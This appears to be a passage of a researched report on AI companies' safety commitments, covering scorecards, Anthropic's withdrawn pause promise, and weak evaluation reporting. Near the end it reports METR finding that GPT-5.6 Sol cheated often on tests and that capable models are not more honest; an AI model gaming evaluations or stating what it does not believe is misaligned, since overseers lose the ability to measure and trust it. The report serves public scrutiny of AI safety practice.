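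In the White House study, the companies that appear in both exercises finished in the same order, except that OpenAI was just ahead of Anthropic. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both exercises rely heavily on the companies' own documents and so could share mistakes.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". This complicates calculating a rate of promises kept, because a company that withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it.

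Reviewers gave each area a letter grade and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. Letting reviewers choose the weights means they can ignore a trivial indicator, but it makes the result difficult to check. Not every reviewer graded every area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every reviewer thought a company mediocre, or that half graded it high and half graded it low. Outsiders can't tell whether the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades is larger than the usual disagreement between reviewers. Wang and colleagues are much more open about this.

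The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it can be hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. To fill the gaps, it sent the companies a survey. The five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places, probably both because careful companies are more willing to answer and because the answers gave reviewers something to reward. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, skipped this one and fell from fourth place to seventh, but its rating also suffered from reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors.

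Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute doing the scoring has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its worries. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's outlook. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

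A panel of worried people will probably set a high standard, which would lower every company's grade. This seems the most likely explanation for the grades in the institute's "existential safety" category, where six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+. A high standard would affect the companies' ranking less. Some findings don't depend on the reviewers' outlook, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework and see whether a pledge to pause has changed.

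Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its customers can adapt them and add the safety controls they need. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. A critic might reply that open models should lose points for this because the danger is real. But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grade, since Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models and both did better. Mistral did badly on safety benchmarks and, according to the institute, has no published safety framework. It had promised one at Seoul, and releasing open weights doesn't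 prevent a company from publishing one.

Making a promise can raise a company's score as well as lower it. The reviewers apparently gave Mistral and the three other companies without a framework a little credit for having signed safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as generic. Mistral thus seems to have received credit for signing a promise that it had still not kept sixteen months after the deadline.

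The index normally appears twice a year. In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition, so the July grades appear to be the latest.

### Does a scorecard punish the company that promises?

The simplest way to track promises is to keep a public list of the broken ones. When someone suggested such a wall of shame in an online discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, who was already collecting this kind of material, was wary because he thought it would discourage companies from making serious promises that outsiders can check. He argued that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any.

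Suppose outsiders care about ten equally important safety steps. Company A promises to take all ten and takes seven. Company B promises nothing and takes one.

| Measure | Company A | Company B | Who looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises broken | 3 | 0 | B |
| Share of promises kept | 7 of 10, or 70% | 0 of 0, so no rate | Can't compare |
| Steps taken | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | A |

Scoring companies by their number of breaches gives B a perfect record because B made no promises. It also gives A a reason to avoid any promise it has even a slight chance of breaking. If next year A promises only the seven steps it is sure of, its breaches fall from three to zero without anyone being safer.

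The share of promises kept is a little better as a measure, since a company gets credit for keeping its word, but it still discourages difficult promises, especially from companies with good records. Suppose a company has kept *k* of its *n* promises and is considering another, which it would keep with probability *p*. Its expected rate after the new promise is (*k* + *p*)/(*n* + 1), which is higher than its current rate only if *p* is greater than *k*/*n*. Company A, at 70%, would raise its expected rate only by making promises it is more than 70% likely to keep. If its record were 95%, it would need to be more than 95% sure.

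A company can also inflate its rate by making promises that are easy to keep. If Company A adds ten of these, such as continuing to publish a safety blog, and keeps them all, it has kept 17 out of 20 and its rate rises from 70% to 85%.

Counting the steps each company takes avoids both problems. A scores seven whether or not it promised those steps, and B scores one. Either company can raise its score only by taking more steps.

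Something like the first row of that table has happened. Of the fifteen disputes about broken promises described earlier, ten concern OpenAI or Anthropic, the top two companies in both the White House study and the AI Safety Index. None concerns Mistral or DeepSeek, which are at the bottom of the index. Stein-Perlman noticed the same pattern in his published list of incidents that reflected badly on the companies' integrity. He explained that OpenAI and Anthropic talk more about safety and make more commitments, so there are more statements they can be criticized for not living up to. At the time he knew of no such incidents at xAI apart from ones involving Elon Musk personally, and he warned readers not to infer that xAI was trustworthy. xAI later promised a framework and a limit on how often its models lie, and soon faced disputes too.

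Counting breaches also discourages companies from admitting past failures. Anthropic had testing shortfalls in its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic reported them. A rival that had worse shortfalls but did not review itself would have fewer breaches counted against it.

In that first discussion, somebody suggested getting round the problem with a table of the steps that companies ought to take, using one colour for companies that never promised a step, another for those that only promised it, and a third for those that took it. Making a promise would then count as progress. Stein-Perlman thought this was an improvement but still preferred to look at what companies do. He said that nearly all the commitments are too weak or vague, that they differ too much between companies to compare, and that statements about the future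 are easy to make. He worried more that a company could truthfully say it was complying with its policy while being unsafe, which makes a record of compliance less useful than a judgement of whether the company is on course to be safe.

That judgement is difficult to make, though. He had wanted his page of integrity incidents to include an overall comparison of the companies, but gave up because he had little confidence in his high-level judgements, especially those he could justify to others. Somebody has to choose the ten steps and decide how much each one matters. The example counts them equally, but A's three failures might include the step that would have prevented a disaster. An action score also takes a lot of upkeep. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't cover any of the past year's models.

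Promises are also worth tracking because other people act on them. If A promised a rival that it would delay a launch and the rival held back its own model in return, A's failure did harm that a score of seven out of ten would not show, while B misled nobody. A record of kept and broken promises is also the best guide to whether a company will keep the next one, which governments need to know before they accept a promise in place of a law.

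Some of the most important promises can't be scored by a company's actions until it is almost too late. When a company pledges to pause if a model is dangerous enough, outsiders can judge the pledge only by its wording and the company's record on smaller matters until the company has such a model.

Promises would also be worth very little if nobody checked them, because a cynical company would have good reason to sign everything for the praise, knowing it wouldn't be criticized for forgetting what it promised. The Brennan Center found that many companies got public goodwill for signing the election accord without having to account for what they did next.

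No study appears to have tested whether scorecards discourage companies from making promises, and the effect is much less certain than it seems in theory. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that more than half the companies answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first, and that the survey was already affecting their internal discussions. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the increase in replies suggests that low grades have not stopped all the companies from responding. The best evidence that scorecards do discourage promises is the weakening of pause pledges. However, the changes that the reviewers describe are mostly about what competitors might do, so companies more likely made them because they feared a rival's next model than because they feared a bad grade.

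The most useful record would have one row for each safety step and two columns, one for what the company promised and one for what it did. Company A would have seven steps promised and taken, and three promised but not taken. Company B would have one step taken without a promise, and nine neither promised nor taken. Readers who care most about safety could count the steps each company took, and those deciding whether to trust A's next promise could look at the three it didn't keep.

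Each promise in such a record also needs a date. If A withdraws its three failing promises a month before they fall due, it will have no breaches and a perfect rate of promises kept, but it will still have taken only seven steps. Only someone who kept the earlier version would know that A had promised ten.

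## What does a company owe outsiders when it changes a commitment?

A promise binds a company very little if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes burdensome, because a company can't break a promise it has already withdrawn. But companies write these policies about models that don't exist yet, and if they could never revise a promise, they might have to do something useless or even harmful to keep it.

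Part of this problem is what economists call *time inconsistency*, where a plan looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. One remedy is *precommitment*, which means taking a step now that makes it hard to back out later. "Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice" (1984), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a clinic in Denver where cocaine users could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff. If a random test later found cocaine, the clinic would mail the letter. A doctor, for example, could address his to the board that licensed him. The arrangement works only if he can't get the letter back when he wants the drug.

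Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being able to bind yourself also helps in dealing with other people, because they can then believe a promise you would otherwise be tempted to break. An AI company needs to give that kind of assurance to a rival that might hold back its own model, or to a government that might hold back a law.

While a company's models are fairly harmless, it can easily promise to pause if they become dangerous. Once it has a dangerous and valuable model, it will predictably want to carry on, and if its own board can amend the policy, it can release itself from the promise. Sometimes, though, a company changes a promise because it has learned something that makes the promise a bad idea. Outsiders have to work out which of these happened, usually from documents the company wrote.

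### The pause promise and its replacement

Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for the level they had reached. It expected its main near-term promises to be "difficult, binding constraints". The wording later changed, but in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

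Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company published it. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans cover what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The recommendations are more demanding, and for the most capable models they would probably require security that could stop even state-backed thieves from stealing the weights. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

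It kept a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. Suppose Anthropic has a model that could speed up AI research dramatically, and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The old and new policies compare roughly as follows:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay while Anthropic has a significant lead |
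| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or close to them, can make the safety argument | Pause | Delay until its protections match theirs |
| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic used an exception | No duty to delay |
| Too little to tell | Pause | No duty to delay |

The last row may matter most, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says the company has changed its starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

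That changes what Anthropic will do about future models. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any existing protection. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model for this.

Anthropic replaced the pause promise with two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, public policy, preventing misuse and making its models behave as intended. Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments", but that it will openly grade its own progress. One goal is to become better at attacking its own systems than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Another is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff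 or models.

By 2 April, less than six weeks later, Anthropic had met two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, so starting them was enough to meet it. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which should be a better test. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it has failed to reach it. It can still do so, but readers can compare roadmaps because past versions stay online.

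The second document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified. If its models pose a significant risk, it must say so even when its rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the argument that stopping while its rivals continue would achieve little, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument in a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

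A report in which a company publicly calls its own product dangerous could be quite informative, because it gives journalists and lawmakers something to act on. But the company can still go ahead after publishing the report, whereas under the old policy the same finding was supposed to stop it.

None of the four later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restored the pause promise. In version 3.1, published that April, Anthropic clarified that it can pause even where the policy doesn't require it to. The latest version appears to be 3.4, from July 2026, which adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but that wording doesn't specify when it would pause.

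### Were the reasons new?

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

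The comparison is with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This is the standard example of precommitment, but it is awkward for Anthropic because the ropes are useful precisely when Ulysses begs to be untied. A better argument for changing a commitment would be that the company now faces a different danger from the one the commitment was meant to address.

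Anthropic made an argument of that kind. It had expected its tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish, so a pause based on evidence like this might persuade nobody.

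Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company might be unable to meet. The research organisation RAND had called its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pause promise by defining its future safeguards so weakly that it would easily satisfy them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and its explanation deserves to be believed, because weak definitions would have attracted much less criticism.

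Williams and Freund explain that the earlier commitment also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that no model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have required it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. That incentive affects outsiders because they rely on the company's own judgement of its test results. Removing the requirement could make those judgements more honest, though the company would still have plenty of commercial reasons to call its models safe.

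In its first RSP, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models when measuring the risk from its own. It explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that danger from other models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous too. By 2026 the company had learned more about its tests and about politics, but it had promised from the start to resist the temptation to keep up with careless rivals, and it was now relying on something close to the argument it had ruled out in 2023.

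Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn". He has a case if the promise was the whole policy, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and the old text had an exception for some situations involving rivals. But the change is plainly a U-turn on whether Anthropic would stop alone. Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite".

The critics complained partly about what people had been led to believe. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it, although they accept most of its reasons for the change. They disliked the new version at first but came to think that being honest about the company's constraints was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely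 to pause.

That defence implies that either Anthropic would have paused, and version 3.0 removed a real protection, or it wouldn't have, and the public promise had been misleading for some time. In the second case, the company should have corrected the promise as soon as its leaders knew they wouldn't pause. An employee involved in the rewrite says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it appeared. A company can reasonably take a while to reach a decision, but outsiders were still reading the old promise during that year.

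Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will drop their own promises to pause and cite Anthropic, without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They add that if the real problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is. This is a strong objection, because a company that drops a promise and gives the lack of regulation as its reason takes on some responsibility for trying to get regulation passed.

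Futurism suspected another motive. On the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and reportedly threatened to cut Anthropic off unless it relaxed its restrictions on military use. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because that dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the pause promise didn't cover, and the rewrite had been in progress for much longer.

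Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold it called AI R&D-4. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. If a model had, Anthropic would have had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had addressed them. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic began using its next model, Mythos, internally on the day version 3.0 took effect.

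There is no public evidence that Anthropic timed the change to suit Mythos, and the company published a discussion of the model's risks six weeks later. Still, the old policy would have required Anthropic to decide whether Mythos had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and the new policy did not.

### Exceptions written in advance

A company can avoid some of this trouble by saying in advance when a promise will stop applying. Anthropic's first RSP had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company made the exception much broader. According to Williams and Freund, it could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making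 the case to the US government for regulation.

Anthropic left the wider exception out of the October 2024 entry in its change log, which describes eleven changes, including several that made the policy less strict. For example, it explained that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It said it was listing only the most notable changes, but an exception that any careless rival could trigger seems at least as notable as the new interval between tests, which it did list.

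OpenAI's exception for rivals, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI must announce when it uses the exception, and it must keep its own standard above its rival's.

Anthropic could likewise have kept the pause promise and used its exception if needed. Williams and Freund think this would have encouraged the company to argue that each new model added very little to the existing danger, even when that wasn't true. Supporters of the rewrite also doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone, and feared that using it at the last moment would teach other companies to abandon promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Those are fair objections, but the exception would have kept the promise in force in every situation it didn't cover, whereas Version 3.0 removed the promise for situations that may never arise.

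Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that one company can't hold back by itself. The AI Safety Index found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta too. If every leading company makes its restraint depend on the others, each can truthfully say that it is waiting for them.

### Two smaller changes before Claude Opus 4

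Anthropic made two less dramatic changes in the spring of 2025. They are easier to judge because both came shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4.

The first concerned ASL-4, the next step on Anthropic's scale of safety levels. In its original policy, the company had promised to define the tests that would warn of an ASL-4 model before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know where the next threshold was before getting near it. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. Anthropic explained in the change log that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

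That is a decent reason, but few people would have seen it. Anthropic's main policy updates page described the March revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds without saying that it replaced an older one. In May, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, then pointed out that the policy still lacked the promised definition of ASL-4.

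An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. This was at best incomplete, because the company's change log records the dropped promise under March 2025. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise also covered the warning tests, which were still missing. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, since changes need board approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That process may make changes slower and more careful, but outsiders don't learn about the changes from it.

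It is impossible to check whether Anthropic broke the promise. The deadline was a point during training, so the answer depends on whether Opus 4 had passed that point before 31 March. Anthropic could also argue that the deadline never arrived, because it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release. ASL-3 security is supposed to prevent people from stealing a model's weights. Until that day, the only insiders it expressly did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning exceptionally skilled people inside the company who work for a government. Anthropic changed a footnote to extend this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for governments, and called the change a minor revision.

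In the change log, Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal the weights added little risk. This argument has some merit, but a single thief could give many people an unguarded model by putting the weights online.

The company did not say whether its security would have met the old standard. An employee who advised on the policy later wrote that protecting the weights from sophisticated technical staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, the old standard, read strictly, would have delayed Opus 4, and Anthropic changed it a week before the release. The new standard may well have been more sensible, but a company that replaces a standard it was about to fail has to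 expect questions about the timing.

### Five tests for a change

Outsiders can judge a change to a commitment by asking five questions:

1. Did the company give notice before the change took effect?
2. Did it give reasons?
3. Did it show the deleted text?
4. Did the change come shortly before a release that the old text would have constrained?
5. Did the company say what the old text would have required?

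The table applies these questions to seven changes in Anthropic's policy. A *redline* is a copy of the policy that marks every deletion and addition.

| Change | Notice | Reasons | Deleted text shown | Before a constrained release | Old requirement stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider exception for rivals, October 2024 | None known | Not in the change log | Not marked | None known | No |
| ASL-4 promise dropped, March 2025 | None known | Yes, in the change log | Partly | Possibly, under two months before Opus 4 | In general terms |
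| Insiders excluded from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | None known | Yes | Yes, in a redline | Probably, about a week before Opus 4 | Old scope stated, but not whether Anthropic met it |
| Pause promise withdrawn, February 2026 | None known | Yes, at length | Described, but not marked | Unclear; internal use of Mythos began that day | Mostly |
| Radiological and nuclear risks removed, February 2026 | None known | No | Not marked | None known | No |
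| Rule on reporting new models' risks narrowed, May 2026 | None known | No | Yes, in a redline | Unclear | No |
| Fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports, July 2026 | None known | Yes | Described | Before a Risk Report, not a model | Yes |

All seven changes are Anthropic's, partly because it keeps old versions of its policy and a change log online, which makes its changes easy to study. If a company replaced its policy without keeping the old one, readers might not notice the change, so a lack of recorded changes would not be a sign of good behaviour.

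The entries in the notice column are the most consistent, and notice is the easiest practice to improve. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can keep that promise without giving any advance notice. It has usually dated its announcements on the day the change took effect. Giving a few weeks' notice in February 2026 would have caused it little difficulty, unless it needed the new rules for a model it was about to use.

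Anthropic explained its withdrawal of the pause promise fairly well. It announced the change openly, described what the old policy had required and admitted that it might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. But smaller changes can be overlooked when they accompany a large one. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and found no explanation in it. There is none in Anthropic's announcement either. Anthropic may simply have decided that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through those weapons, a reason it could have given in one sentence.

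In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to record the differences between versions in the change log. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to the announcement for a summary. In July 2026, Anthropic's online list of versions included a redline for each of the three minor revisions since February, but none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A redline of that rewrite would have been mostly crossed-out text and hard to read. A table listing each old promise as kept, moved, weakened or dropped would have been more useful to readers.

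A redline isn't enough on its own, as the May 2026 change to the 30-day rule from the Mythos dispute shows. That rule covers publishing a discussion of an internal model's risks. Seven weeks after publishing the Mythos discussion, Anthropic announced that it had "refined" its approach to such updates. The current text no longer lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that trigger this duty for internal models. There may be a good reason, since the public can't ask an internal model for help with a weapon. But readers can't tell from the word "refined" that the rule now covers less, and few will open a redline to find out.

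The July 2026 change is a better example, even though it also weakened a promise. Anthropic wrote that it would now share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees "rather than with all regular-clearance Anthropic staff". It explained that the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Someone who reads only the change log can see what the staff lost and decide whether the reason is good enough.

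### What an explanation can repair

On Scanlon's account of promising, the person who received an assurance can release the speaker from it, but nobody can do this for a promise made to the public. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither can speak for an engineer who joined because of the pause promise, or a rival that adopted a similar policy. Governments and other AI companies were among those relying on the RSP. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that governments drew on these policies when writing laws.

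Outsiders can learn from a full explanation how the change affects them, but it doesn't undo what they did because of the promise. Advance notice can do more, because it comes while they can still act. The engineer could object before the change took effect, and a lawmaker who had accepted the promise in place of a rule could reconsider.

An explanation can nearly make up for changing a promise if it shows that the old promise had stopped serving its purpose. Anthropic gave such a reason for no longer grouping capabilities into levels, and if it had plainly announced that it was dropping the ASL-4 promise, there would have been little left to complain about. It is much harder to make up for a change that frees the company from a burden the promise was meant to impose. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 made its withdrawal of the pause promise mostly honest, and withdrawing it may even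 have been right, but the explanation did not entitle the company to the trust it had gained by promising to pause even if others did not.

The more a change weakens a commitment, the more a company owes outsiders. For a clarification, a redline and a sentence of explanation are enough. A company that weakens or withdraws a safety promise should publish the change in advance, list it by name, and say what the old text would have required of the models it is training or about to release. It should also apply the old text to those models or say that it can't. In May 2025 Anthropic could have written that the previous policy would have required it to protect Opus 4's weights from sophisticated insiders, that its security did not do this, if that was true, and that it was releasing the model anyway because it thought the risk was small. Readers might have disagreed with the decision, but they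 would have known about it before the model came out.

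## When does a company deserve credit for safety work?

Companies also do safety work that nobody made them promise, and they usually want credit for it. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued that a company that identifies a good safety measure should adopt it, announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is doing so. He argued that the announcement draws attention to the measure, makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it some credit and helps push its rivals to do the same. If he is right, critics can encourage safety work with little effort by giving credit for it, and those who never do are missing that opportunity.

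The objection is that someone can write a post about taking risks seriously in an afternoon, and if the post earns as much goodwill as the work would have, the company has less reason to do the work. Some critics would give no credit for essays, petitions or expressions of concern, only for steps that are harder for a company to take, such as letting outside testers publish their findings without its approval.

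Credit is most useful when it goes to things a careless company would find hard to do. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and half are careless. If 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones publish a post about their dedication to safety, the chance that a company with such a post is careful is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any company. If 90% of the careful ones but only 10% of the careless ones would let outsiders inspect their test records, the chance that a company willing to do so is careful is 90%.

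Four questions help with any particular claim:

1. Did the action happen as the company describes it?
2. Was it this company's doing?
3. Did it cost the company something, or change an outcome?
4. Does the published evidence support the conclusion that the company draws?

### Evaluation reports and the missing step

System cards usually do well on the first three questions. The companies run the tests themselves, and testing takes staff and time. The cards do less well at justifying their conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results and declared their models safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

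His clearest example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI reported its results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, meaning it was becoming so easy that strong models would all get similar scores. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not crossed the High threshold.

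The threshold is about what a novice could do with the model's help, while the tests measure how well the model answers questions. OpenAI needed to explain how the test results relate to the threshold, but it didn't, and it didn't say what score would have changed its mind. It might have said that a novice with excellent written advice would still fail in the laboratory, which could well have been true, and cited a trial in which novices did fail. As Stein-Perlman points out, the results on their own seem to suggest that o3 was dangerous.

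He found similar gaps elsewhere. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human performance. For an earlier Claude model, Anthropic had said that one biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention its earlier statement.

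Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Extra attempts can make this much difference because a model that solves a task 15% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Real users can often try again, too. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with better methods.

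He admits that he cherry-picked these examples of bad testing, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. A more systematic comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), is milder but also calls for more transparency where developers' reporting "remains limited".

By 2026 the companies had fixed some of this, partly by making the argument unnecessary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A company that assumes its model is dangerous doesn't have to prove that it is safe, so the gap in the o3 argument no longer matters. OpenAI then has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and the GPT-5.3-Codex jailbreaks suggest that this step can be just as weak. The GPT-5.6 card also plots results against reasoning effort, where earlier cards might have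 given a single score. This is an improvement because, if the curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, readers can see that the test hasn't found the model's limit.

The missing step still matters when a company says a model is below a threshold. OpenAI says that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. METR (2026) tested the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had great trouble measuring its abilities because it cheated so often. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

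It still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement, citing other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. Those reasons aren't overwhelming, but readers can see them and disagree. They also don't confirm OpenAI's own claim about the High level, because High is a lower bar than Critical.

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports contain long arguments, so the step is no longer missing there. METR found the February argument on automated research inadequate, but an argument that outsiders can fault is still better than none, and Anthropic deserves some credit for writing it down.

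### Safetywashing

Sometimes a company runs a "safety" test that mostly measures something else. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined whether AI safety benchmarks track safety. They used the word, adapted from "greenwashing", to mean presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" combined the results of dozens of models on standard capability tests into a single score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and for flattering the user, had little connection with capability. On a test of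 knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

The correlated benchmarks still have value, because a model that knows more does repeat fewer falsehoods. But the company would have made that improvement anyway, so it doesn't earn credit under the third question. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how far a safety benchmark correlates with capability, which would let readers discount the results themselves.

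Later work has mostly strengthened the warning. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues released MASK, the lying benchmark that xAI later adopted for its threshold. It measures a model's accuracy separately from its honesty, meaning whether its statements match its beliefs. The larger models they tested were more accurate but not more honest. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a very capable model, also supports the warning. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, criticizes companies more broadly for making sweeping claims after testing narrow tasks.

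### What the outside testers could do and say

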